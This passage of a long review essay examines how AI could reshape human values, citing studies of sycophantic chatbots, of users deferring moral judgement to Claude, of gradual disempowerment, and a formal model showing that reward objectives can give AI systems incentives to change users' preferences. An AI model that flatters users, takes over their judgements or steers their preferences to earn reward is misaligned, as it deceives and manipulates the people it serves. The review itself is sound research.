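Later evidence doesn't settle the matter, but it shows that fines need not backfire. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month to 96 after the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced a fine at its 32 children's centres. The town had first consulted parents and explained the trouble that lateness caused staff. It also set fines that rose with the delay and the parents' income, and kept the option of excluding a child, so parents could not conclude that a small payment was the worst they faced. However, there was no comparison group. *Is a Fine Still a Price?* (Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues) used an online survey to ask people about the Haifa situation. Respondents expected less lateness with a fine, and their moral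 concerns did not shift as Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested, though people may act differently at a real day-care centre than they predict in a survey.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experiments and found that payments can displace moral motives or reinforce them. The strength of the original motive seems to matter. Bowles describes a field experiment with 1,261 prospective blood donors in which an offer of money made committed donors substantially less likely to give blood. The offer may have slightly encouraged people with little prior interest, but that difference could easily have been due to chance. AI makes such payments easier to introduce, because software can cheaply record and price small acts that nobody used to count, such as helping a colleague. If the pattern among blood donors holds more widely, paying for these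 acts would do the most harm among people who were already helping.

### Security in youth and sources of energy

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued in *The Silent Revolution* (1977) that people value most what is scarce, and that their basic priorities largely form before adulthood. Europeans who grew up with hunger and war therefore kept caring most about order and economic stability, even after they became prosperous. Their children, who grew up secure, cared more about self-expression and having a say. If he is right, a society's values change mainly as one generation replaces another, so AI's effect on the values of today's children might not be fully visible for decades. That effect would depend on whether AI made their homes more secure or put their parents out of work.

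The main criticism is that some of the apparent change in values came from how Inglehart measured them. His standard question asked people to choose among four national goals, one of which was fighting rising prices. In the 1990s Harold Clarke and colleagues argued that when unemployment replaced inflation as the main economic worry, people anxious about jobs stopped choosing that goal and so looked less materialistic, even if their values hadn't changed.

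In *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), the historian Ian Morris argues that the way a society obtains energy largely determines which values help it succeed. Foragers, who moved often and could store little, tended to resist hierarchy. Farming societies needed large, organised workforces, and most accepted kings and the authority of men over women. Industrial societies have favoured equality and tolerated less violence. Critics find this too deterministic. Classical Athens fits the theory poorly, since it was a farming society whose male citizens governed themselves as equals. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard objected that people regard their values as true, not as useful. If everyone believed their values were only adaptations to an energy supply, those values might stop working.

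Tomašev and colleagues include a similar idea in their model of assistants that pull users towards their past values. At each step, people's values also move part of the way towards whichever values are most rewarded under current conditions, which can change suddenly. Highly capable AI could therefore make old values less rewarding while assistants slow people's adjustment. Slower adjustment isn't always bad, since people may have good reason to resist the values that are rewarded.

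### The return to effort and skill

A constructed example shows how far a change in rewards could move a population's values through imitation alone. Suppose that 80 per cent of people prize hard work and the other 20 per cent prize charm, which makes the odds 4 to 1. People tend to copy those who do well, and in each round of copying, hard work spreads 10 per cent faster than charm. Then AI takes over most of the tasks at which hard workers excelled, while charm still wins friends and customers. Now charm spreads 10 per cent faster. After 30 rounds the odds are

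$$\frac{4}{1.1^{30}} \approx 0.23$$

so only about 19 per cent of people still prize hard work, though nobody was persuaded of anything.

The size of the advantage matters most. If charm spread only 2 per cent faster, 69 per cent of people would still prize hard work after 30 rounds. The advantage also has to last. Whether the forecast is alarming depends on the length of a round. Thirty rounds would take 30 years if people reconsidered whom to copy every year, but more than 700 years if each round were a generation.

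The example also assumes that people copy success and pay no attention to what is common. Bowles's survey includes a model that allows for both. The number of copies that each person who prizes hard work leaves after one round is

$$r = 1 + c\,\sigma\,(p - k) + (1 - c)(b_H - b_C)$$

Here *p* is the share of people who prize hard work, *k* is the share at which conformity favours neither hard work nor charm, and σ is the strength of conformity. The benefit of prizing hard work is *b*<sub>H</sub>, the benefit of prizing charm is *b*<sub>C</sub>, and *c* is the weight on conformity as opposed to benefits. For charm, the last two terms change sign.

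Suppose *k* is one half and 80 per cent of people prize hard work. Conformity then favours hard work, and if its effect outweighs the lost benefits, that share doesn't fall at all. If the effect is slightly too small, a few people switch to prizing charm, which weakens the pressure to prize hard work and leads more people to switch. Once most people prize charm, conformity also favours charm. With a constant gap in benefits, a society could therefore go on prizing hard work long after hard work lost its benefits, and abandon it quickly once the decline began.

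AI may also leave people with less skill, and so with less reason to take pride in it. In the mathematical model of *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), people become skilled through their own effort. Better AI assistance can leave more of them with low skill, and under some conditions this lowers total welfare. Schools may make matters worse. *Training for Obsolescence?* (2025) models a school that uses AI to teach one skill more efficiently and so gives it more time, just as AI lowers the wage for that skill. Some of that time is taken from traits outside the academic curriculum, which schools tend to neglect because they have no market price. The older anthropological evidence suggested that adults raise children to suit the economy, but the school in this model responds to AI by preparing children for work that is losing its value. Both models show what could happen under their assumptions,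 but they don't measure how often it does.

### The price of praise and company

People usually have to earn one another's sympathy and approval, for example by listening in return or apologising after a quarrel. Users can get both from a chatbot with almost no effort. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with or flatters users whether or not they deserve it.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable. People who talked to it came away more certain they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Rathje and colleagues in which agreeable chatbots also led people to rate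 themselves as more intelligent and empathetic.

These effects followed brief conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned participants with a chatbot to one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them, while a fourth group had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. By the end, users of the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral chatbot, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations.

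The difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure in advance as exploratory. Users of the affirming chatbot spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral one, and they did not rate themselves significantly further above the average person. Their lower satisfaction seems to have come from comparing the people in their lives with the chatbot, which they felt understood them almost as well. In a separate experiment, a single conversation with an affirming chatbot led people to expect that making a friend or relative understand them would take slightly more effort. If such expectations last, people may come to see patience with a difficult friend as an unnecessary burden rather than as part of friendship, though nobody has yet shown that this happens.

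Longer use may matter more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people who already used chatbots and found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at follow-up, the number who described the relationship as at least partly companionship rose from 173 to 217. However, some people may have turned to chatbots because their friendships were already weakening. A four-week randomised trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), gives some evidence that design matters. Whether people typed or talked, and what they discussed, affected how emotionally dependent they became.

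Flattery doesn't reliably change people's opinions. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. The versions ranged from one instructed to put accuracy above agreement to one that agreed with almost anything. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

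It did affect what people thought of the chatbot. In a separate test where someone kept pressing a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary version 60 per cent and the most agreeable version 9 per cent. Yet users found the accurate version the least respectful and least satisfying. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots, 55 per cent most wanted to continue with the affirming one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. So even a company that doesn't want to change anyone has a reason to make its chatbot flattering if it trains the chatbot on users' approval.

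### Which behaviour earns attention

On social media, likes and shares reward people for what they post. William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021). When people received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they were more likely to express it again. Two experiments with 240 people in a simulated network gave evidence that the feedback caused this. Users also adjusted to how much outrage was normal among the people they followed. In politically extreme networks, where outrage was common, they responded less to feedback on their own posts.

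Brady and colleagues measured what people wrote, not how angry they were or what they valued. Someone can learn to sound outraged as a social convention, without feeling it. But the outrage can become sincere through habit, or as people justify their behavior to themselves. Readers who take feigned outrage as sincere also get a distorted idea of what their community condemns.

AI affects these rewards by controlling how many people see a post. The feed algorithm on X that promoted political activists gave them a larger audience, and therefore more likes to learn from. AI can also reward more helpful behaviour. Kanwal and Tran describe an experiment in which researchers added simple automated agents to a network of people. The agents encouraged cooperation only between particular pairs, yet cooperation rose across the network. As with outrage, the rise would be evidence of a lasting change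 in values only if it continued after the encouragement stopped.

### Reasons to invest in people

States and firms reward people too, through wages, schools and public services. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that they do so mainly because people bring in taxes and profits, or can threaten their hold on power. Governments build schools because educated workers pay more tax, and firms offer generous salaries because they need scarce skills. If AI can do nearly all work more cheaply, those investments stop paying off. Workers lose the power to bargain by withholding their labour, and governments come to depend on tax from a few AI companies. A preference for human teachers would not save many teaching jobs, because governments would have less reason to fund schools and parents would have less money to pay for them.

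Drago and Laine compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of some countries with large oil or mineral wealth to neglect their people. They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average rich country. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and about 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

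Drago and Laine's examples show that resource wealth doesn't settle how a government treats people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and an autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway used its oil money to build a fund now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine reply that few countries can copy Norway quickly, because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. Oman's rulers had to fear revolt, but AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could remove that fear for rulers elsewhere.

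When *The Intelligence Curse* was posted on the forum LessWrong, one commenter rejected the standard account of the resource curse and objected that Norway and Congo, both examples in the paper, differ in too many ways to show why they turned out differently. Another thought that economic incentives work too slowly to be the main danger, and that AI-enabled coups or propaganda were more urgent. The authors replied that competition between states and firms does act slowly, but that a lot could happen in a few years of rapid AI progress. They added that coups become easier once the economy no longer needs most people. Their answer about coups is reasonable, but it doesn't fix the comparison with oil states, which remains the weakest part of the argument.

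*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) accepts the argument as part of a wider worry that people will gradually lose control of their institutions. It proposes taxing AI use now, before governments lose their reasons to look after citizens. But such a tax would make governments more dependent on AI revenue, so it would help only if voters could insist on how governments spent the money.

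Pensioners give some reason to think that voters could. Most pay less tax than they did while working, and their pensions and health care cost governments a great deal, yet elected governments are reluctant to cut either. Pensioners are protected by their votes, but also by a widespread belief that they earned their support through decades of work. People who never had the chance to work could not appeal to that belief. Their treatment would depend partly on whether other voters still thought an income has to be earned.

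## How AI changes whom people trust and which institutions pass on values

People get most of their beliefs from others and rarely check them. A patient takes an antibiotic because a doctor prescribed it, and the doctor relied on trials that other people ran. People acquire many of their values the same way. Children learn that cheating is shameful years before they could give a reason. Few voters worked out for themselves that pensioners have earned their support; they took the idea from parents, trade unions, churches and newspapers.

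Trust matters separately from evidence because it can affect a person's views on many questions at once. A good argument about a housing law may change someone's view of that law, but someone who comes to trust a new adviser will tend to accept its answers on housing, family quarrels and whatever comes up later. If Alice starts asking her AI assistant what she used to ask her doctor, the assistant can influence her without persuading her by argument.

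AI can replace a person's adviser or do the work inside an institution that people already trust. It can also make an institution less dependent on people's labour and consent, so the institution has less reason to respond to them. How much this matters for values depends on whether institutions shape values or only reflect them.

### Evidence from Germany and India

Institutions and values usually change together, so it is hard to tell which causes which. The division of Germany is unusually good evidence, because the occupying powers drew the border without asking the inhabitants what kind of state they wanted. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Goodbye Lenin (or Not?)*, compared the attitudes of East and West Germans after 1990, when both lived under the same laws again. East Germans had spent 45 years under a communist regime that redistributed income heavily. In surveys, they were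 more likely than West Germans to hold the state responsible for people's financial security, and the difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest.

About a third of the difference came from self-interest, because the East had become poorer and so gained more from redistribution, according to NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences*, a summary of the research. East Germans were also more likely to think that social conditions, not individual effort, decide how people fare. That is a belief about the world, so part of the apparent difference in values may be a difference in beliefs.

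Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the attitudes of East and West Germans to converge within 20 to 40 years. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (2023) found that they still differed 27 years after reunification, and that convergence had slowed. Evidence from Germans born after reunification suggests that parents passed on some of what the East German state had taught them, even after it disappeared in 1990.

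Germany's division was not a true experiment, though. In 2020 the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the two regions already differed in many ways before the war, and that about a fifth of the East's population fled to the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If people who disliked a powerful state were the most likely to leave, those who stayed would have favoured it more even if communism had changed nobody's mind. The emigrants would have belonged to the older generations, so their departure could also explain part of the age pattern.

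Attitudes in rural India seem to have moved much faster. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) used yearly surveys of women in 180 villages to compare changes in the 21 villages that received cable television between 2001 and 2003 with changes in villages where access stayed the same. After cable arrived, women found domestic violence acceptable in fewer situations, had a weaker preference for sons and reported more autonomy. More girls went to school and women had fewer children. Some of these effects were as large as the difference associated with about five more years of education.

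Cable companies didn't choose villages at random, but Jensen and Oster argue that differences in how the villages were already changing don't explain the results. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2019), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reran the analysis and mostly reproduced it, but found no effect on women without any education. When they rebuilt the measures of attitudes using firmer theory, the effect on tolerance of violence shrank and the effect on autonomy weakened. They also found errors in the school enrolment data and doubted that the sample was large enough. Some women may also have learned from television which answers sounded respectable.

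On balance, both cases support the claim that institutions shape values, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much. Neither involves AI, and television differs importantly from a chatbot because everyone in an Indian village saw the same programmes and could discuss them.

### When an AI replaces a trusted adviser

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) classified 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They measured how often a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic, Claude's developer.

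Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince the person that the forest is worthless scrubland. It might press them to rank economic needs above nature when that doesn't reflect their values. Or it might write a public comment for them that misstates their position. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation could lead to such harm, which they call disempowerment potential.

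A small AI model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Occasionally asking for the AI's opinion on a question of values counted as mild, regularly treating it as the judge of right and wrong as moderate, and systematically handing moral judgement over to it as severe. The software then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers did not have to read private chats.

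Severe potential for false beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The severe rates for moral judgements and actions were lower, but above 0.01 per cent. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those on health, and less than 1 per cent of those on software development, which accounts for around 40 per cent of use.

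Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the AI had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. The researchers found no case where a user's moral judgement had demonstrably been distorted. But they could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation, and people whose values have shifted seldom see the new ones as a mistake.

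AI comes closest to replacing a friend or a priest in the conversations about moral judgement. Sharma and colleagues analysed 7,883 of these that were rated moderate or severe, about one in 190 of the whole sample. Users asked whether they had been wrong, or whether a partner was manipulating them. Claude often judged the partner's character instead of helping users work out what they thought acceptable, and users rarely objected.

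These rates are rough. The classifier came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so an error of one level could mean confusing moderate with severe. Because these harms are so rare, wrongly marking even one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076 per cent. But the first step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which lowers the figure. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they could not see someone shift their trust from friends to an AI over several months.

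Sharma and colleagues also had no comparison with human advice. People already take advice from friends, who also take sides, and from horoscopes, which are no better informed than Claude. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone can be reasonable, as when patients defer to doctors. But doctors have professional duties and years of ethical training, and patients can file complaints about them.

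In a small minority of the conversations, users trusted Claude enough to defer to it strongly. In one group of 539 conversations, most users who treated Claude as an authority cast it as an expert or mentor, but some called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. The classifier also wrongly included users who had ordered Claude to call them master. Users depended on Claude to a moderate or severe degree in 3,850 conversations, and about a quarter of those users seemed to have no human support left. Signs of actual harm were more common where users deferred to Claude more, though people already in trouble may be more likely to defer.

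Milder trust is probably far more common. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of an affirming chatbot became nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. People may also keep trusting an assistant whose information about them is out of date.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a higher share of approving ratings than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which users had visibly adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their own values, presumably because many of them already regretted it. The kinds of conversations that worried the researchers also became more common among rated ones between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed.

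Training on approval could therefore encourage AI to take over people's judgements. To test this, the researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited Claude to do so and had a reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers. Picking from more answers made little difference to how often the chosen answer took over the user's judgement, so the reward model neither noticeably worsened the problem nor corrected it.

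### When AI does an institution's work

People may keep trusting a court, a school or a benefits office as AI does more of its work. The institution keeps its name and authority, but the values it passes on can change. When a benefits officer accepts a late form from a widow, she and everyone she tells learn that rules leave room for mercy. They learn something different when software rejects the form, even if it applies the rules correctly.

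*Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI can weaken institutions even if each system does what its user wants and never produces a harmful answer. It describes government as a loop in which citizens send in votes, complaints and appeals, officials turn these into decisions, and citizens respond to those decisions. AI can damage this loop at several points.

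AI can overwhelm public consultation. Many agencies must accept and consider comments on a proposed rule, and they have coped because writing a comment takes effort. With AI, one person can send thousands of different, plausible comments, each unobjectionable on its own. An agency that can't read them all may demand more complicated forms or charge for faster handling, which favours people with time and money. It may also let an AI sort the comments, and the sorting would then determine whose comments officials read. Activists caused similar trouble with little technology after the 2020 American election, when they sent so many requests for records that officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert staff from running elections.

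Decisions may also become harder to challenge when AI makes them. A lawyer can cross-examine an official about the reasons for refusing a benefit, but an AI's stated reasoning may not match how it reached its answer. If a system makes millions of decisions, people would not have time to review each one, and trade secrets may prevent a court from examining how the system works.

AI developers write principles for their models, sometimes called a constitution, that set out which requests to refuse and how to treat contested subjects. A government that uses such a model in its ministries also brings in those principles, which voters did not choose.

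If many people consult the same model, their agreement also becomes worth less. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed how a group can be wiser than its members. Suppose 101 people vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

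If they all follow an AI adviser that is right 80 per cent of the time, each person becomes a better judge, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80 per cent because they all make the same mistakes. Examining any one person's conversation with the adviser would not reveal this problem.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues acknowledge that real voters were never fully independent, since voters read the same newspapers. But they argue that AI assistants are involved in far more of the day than newspapers are, and that a newspaper's rivals can attack its errors in public but cannot see errors made in a private chat. This seems right, though the size of the effect is unknown. The researchers also say that AI could have the opposite effect and harden people's separate opinions by agreeing with everyone.

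Not all of their examples fit the claim. In January 2024, a fake recording of President Biden's voice urging people not to vote in the primary reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters. That was plain deception, which a well-behaved system would have refused to help with. Großmann's example of predictive policing fits better. Software sends police where past records show crime, the police record more crime because they are there, and the software then sends more police. This can happen even when every record is accurate. *AI safety is not a model property* had earlier argued more generally that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model.

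*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that AI could also improve institutions' record keeping and coordination and reduce corruption, depending on whether it supports human oversight or replaces it. Where clerks take bribes, citizens might have good reason to trust software more than the clerks. But an office that starts by using AI to support its staff may later let it replace their oversight. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that once institutions have built their work around AI, they find it easier to improve the AI than to imagine doing the work without it.

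### The argument for gradual disempowerment

The risks described so far arise while people still run most institutions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that if institutions no longer needed people, humanity could permanently lose control of its future, even if no AI seized power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, so they have had to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. The researchers think the need for human work matters more, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

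Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of American output, and about 60 per cent of output goes to workers. People earn money by working and spend it on what they want, which is why someone who wants coffee can reliably buy it. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose income and bargaining power. Firms that insisted on human decisions would lose business to competitors that let AI decide. People and companies would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, which would speed up the change. Some people might still live comfortably on state payments or investments, but what the economy produced would depend less and less on what people wanted.

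The argument bears most directly on values through culture. Until now, an idea could survive only if people believed and repeated it. Harmful ideas have often spread, but those that ruined a community tended to disappear along with it. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such ideas alive without human believers. People slowly learned to distrust spam, but AI systems could produce seductive new ideas faster than people learn to resist them.

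Kulveit and colleagues give a small example of a pattern spreading partly because machines reproduce it easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, though this did little harm.

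States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can quietly decline to carry out a cruel order. A government with AI soldiers and officials would no longer face such refusals, and it would also depend less on taxpayers. Elections might continue, but politicians might increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean.

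Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because fixing a problem in one can create a weakness in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state for money even though it no longer needs them. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they hear.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account treats technology as the driving force and leaves out people's reactions. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. The account includes only feedback that makes matters worse, but in real societies people notice what is happening, argue about it and organise against it. They may also act before a threat arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail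 can bring it down by withdrawing their money.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that people might not notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Those who held back would lose out to those who didn't, and companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. They cite the tobacco industry, which did this for decades. But the same history supports Jedlička, because many governments eventually restricted smoking and attitudes turned against it. That reversal depended on doctors, journalists and voters who did not need the industry's help to do their work. Whether a similar correction could happen with AI depends on how many such people would still be working independently of it.

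Competition also constrains a government less than it constrains firms in the same market. A government can set rules for every firm at once, although governments compete with each other too. So the argument shows that the danger is real, but not that people would fail to stop it. Jedlička's alternative isn't very comforting either, since it includes major social conflict, possibly before advanced AI arrives.

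Kulveit and colleagues count a system as aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and note that culture shapes what people want. By this definition, a culture that taught people to be content without any influence would count as well aligned. They suggest measuring influence directly, for instance by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make or how much popular culture people still create. Such measures would detect a loss of control that satisfaction surveys could miss.

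### Competition, delay and distrust

Competition between AI systems would help if they made different mistakes. Suppose the 101 voters split about equally among five AI advisers, each right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority would then be right about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent if everyone used the same adviser. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend something similar for government, which is to run several models on the same cases and investigate where they disagree. The benefit shrinks if companies train their models on similar text with similar methods. Companies also compete for users' approval, so competition could protect people from one shared slant while making flattery worse.

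Institutions such as courts and schools rarely reorganise within a year, which gives people time to object to changes. Earlier societies had decades to adjust to the printing press, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect societies to have only years to adjust to AI. Institutions may also stop delaying change when leaders feel threatened. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* suggests that even wars between smaller powers could lead governments to give AI systems more access and freedom of action, though nobody has tested this. The German evidence also implies that families that preserve old values against AI's influence could later preserve values that AI had given them, long after people had fixed or abandoned the system responsible.

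People also resist when they feel pushed, a response psychologists call reactance. In the basic-income experiment, covert persuasion made users slightly less willing to keep using the chatbot. But users who ask an AI for a verdict don't feel pushed, and in the Claude conversations they seldom argued with the answer. Most of those who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. People who had sent an AI's words to someone else were the quickest to feel regret, because an angry or baffled reply showed them that something was wrong. A person who has slowly taken on an adviser's values may get no such reply, particularly if their friends use the same adviser.

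## Objectives that follow people's preferences as they change

Developers could give an AI system a tracking objective, which is to satisfy people's preferences as they change. If Alice comes to want fast food, an assistant with this objective orders it, and if she later goes back to vegetables, it helps with those. Nobody has to decide which of her wishes is the real one, and the assistant never holds her to a resolution she has outgrown. But like the heating system that gets people used to the cold, the assistant can succeed by changing what she wants. How strongly training favours changing Alice's preferences depends on whose ratings the objective counts, how far ahead the system looks, and what happens when developers retrain it on people whose preferences it has already changed.

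### A model in which the judge can change

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state with some probability. A reward function scores each step, and the system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function doesn't change, which suits a video game where a coin is always worth ten points.

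Carroll and colleagues drop that assumption in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process, which has five parts:

$$M = \langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states the outside world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions open to the AI. Θ is the set of evaluative states the person could come to have, and θ is any one of them. *T* gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given their present states and the AI's action, so it includes any influence the AI has on the person. *R*<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score the person in evaluative state θ gives to a step in which the AI takes action *a* in state *s* and the world moves to *s*′. The same person can therefore score the same step differently before and after a change of mind.

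A policy is optimal for θ if it earns the highest expected total when *R*<sub>θ</sub> scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal for every θ the person could reach. Developers then have to choose a rule for scoring whole histories, which determines whose ratings count and when. Choosing this rule is the hard part. Carroll and colleagues prove that once developers have chosen it, the problem turns back into an ordinary Markov decision process.

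The choice remains even if a single reward function takes the person's state of mind as an input, like any other fact about the world. That function must still give one score for showing Bob a video that he hates today and will love tomorrow. Using the score he gives today means adopting one of the disputed rules.

The model also gives influence a precise meaning. An AI's policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of how their evaluative states develop, compared with an AI that does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if this is true of every optimal policy π*:

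$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi^*) \neq P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here *H* is the optimization horizon, the number of steps the system takes into account, and π<sub>noop</sub> is the policy of always doing nothing. The definition is deliberately broad enough to cover a system that changes people only as a side effect of pursuing something else.

### Whose ratings count

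Carroll and colleagues compare eight flawed objectives, three of which follow people's preferences as they change. Real-time reward adds up the ratings a person gives at each step. Final reward scores the whole history by the person's ratings at the end. Myopic reward counts only the rating for the current step.

Their main example is Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his ordinary self. His scores depend on which Bob is asked:

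| | System shows conspiracy theories | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | 10 |
| Converted Bob | 100 | −100 |

With real-time reward, a system that converts Bob loses 100 points on the first step, because ordinary Bob is still rating it, and gains 100 on every step after that. Over *H* steps, converting him earns 100*H* − 200 points and leaving him alone earns 10*H*. The system therefore leaves him alone over two steps (0 points against 20) but converts him over three (100 against 30). With final reward, the initial loss disappears because converted Bob also rates his own conversion. Converting him then earns more even over a single step, 100 points against 10.

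A myopic system would not turn ordinary Bob into a conspiracy theorist. But if he were already one, it would show him conspiracy theories at every step, because he now rates them highly.

Each objective has a reasonable motive. Optimizing real-time reward respects what a person wants at each moment. Optimizing final reward makes sense because people are often better able to judge an experience afterwards, as when someone is glad to have finished a hard course. However, the AI may have shaped the preferences behind that later judgment.

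Adding up scores from different times makes sense only if 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and no method of collecting ratings guarantees that. One possible reply is that if ordinary Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score it at −100,000, and conversion would then raise the total only after a very long time. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could raise his own scores in the same way, and nothing would stop each from using ever more extreme scores to outweigh the other's.

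Optimizing real-time reward can even lead a system to choose something that the person always likes less than the alternative. Suppose Alice ordinarily gives plain speaking 5 points and flattery 0, but flattery puts her in a good mood in which she gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, plain speaking earns 15 points, while flattering her twice and then speaking plainly earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Alice would choose plain speaking in either mood, so the situation isn't normatively ambiguous. The numbers come from an abstract example by Carroll and colleagues.

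No formula that uses only the scores can fix this, because a welcome influence can produce the same scores. Carroll and colleagues give Diana the same scores as Bob. She is tired and scrolling on the couch, and she doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more. Many people would accept Diana's nudge and reject Bob's conversion. An objective that treats the two cases alike must get at least one of them wrong, so telling them apart requires information that the scores don't contain.

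Existing systems resemble these objectives. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to real-time reward, since users click according to their tastes at the time. Training on human comparisons of finished answers resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because the rater judges after reading everything, and myopic reward if the whole answer counts as one step. Kanwal and Tran also conclude from the model that once preferences can change, alignment is underdetermined until someone says which preferences count.

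The match is loose, however. It assumes that the system can tell which evaluative state a person is in, and that people in the same state change in the same ways. In standard chatbot training, the rater is also usually a paid worker rather than the user. Any incentive is then to impress the rater, and the chatbot carries the resulting habits into its conversations with users. The match is much closer when companies train on users' own ratings.

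### How far ahead the system looks

Bob's conversion began to pay only at the third step, which suggests that the horizon matters. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about this. Suppose a person can be in one of two evaluative states, θ<sub>old</sub> and θ<sub>new</sub>, nothing happens by chance, and some action within the AI's reach moves the person permanently from the old state to the new one. Let *r̄* be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. Theorem 1 concerns cases in which some policy π satisfies

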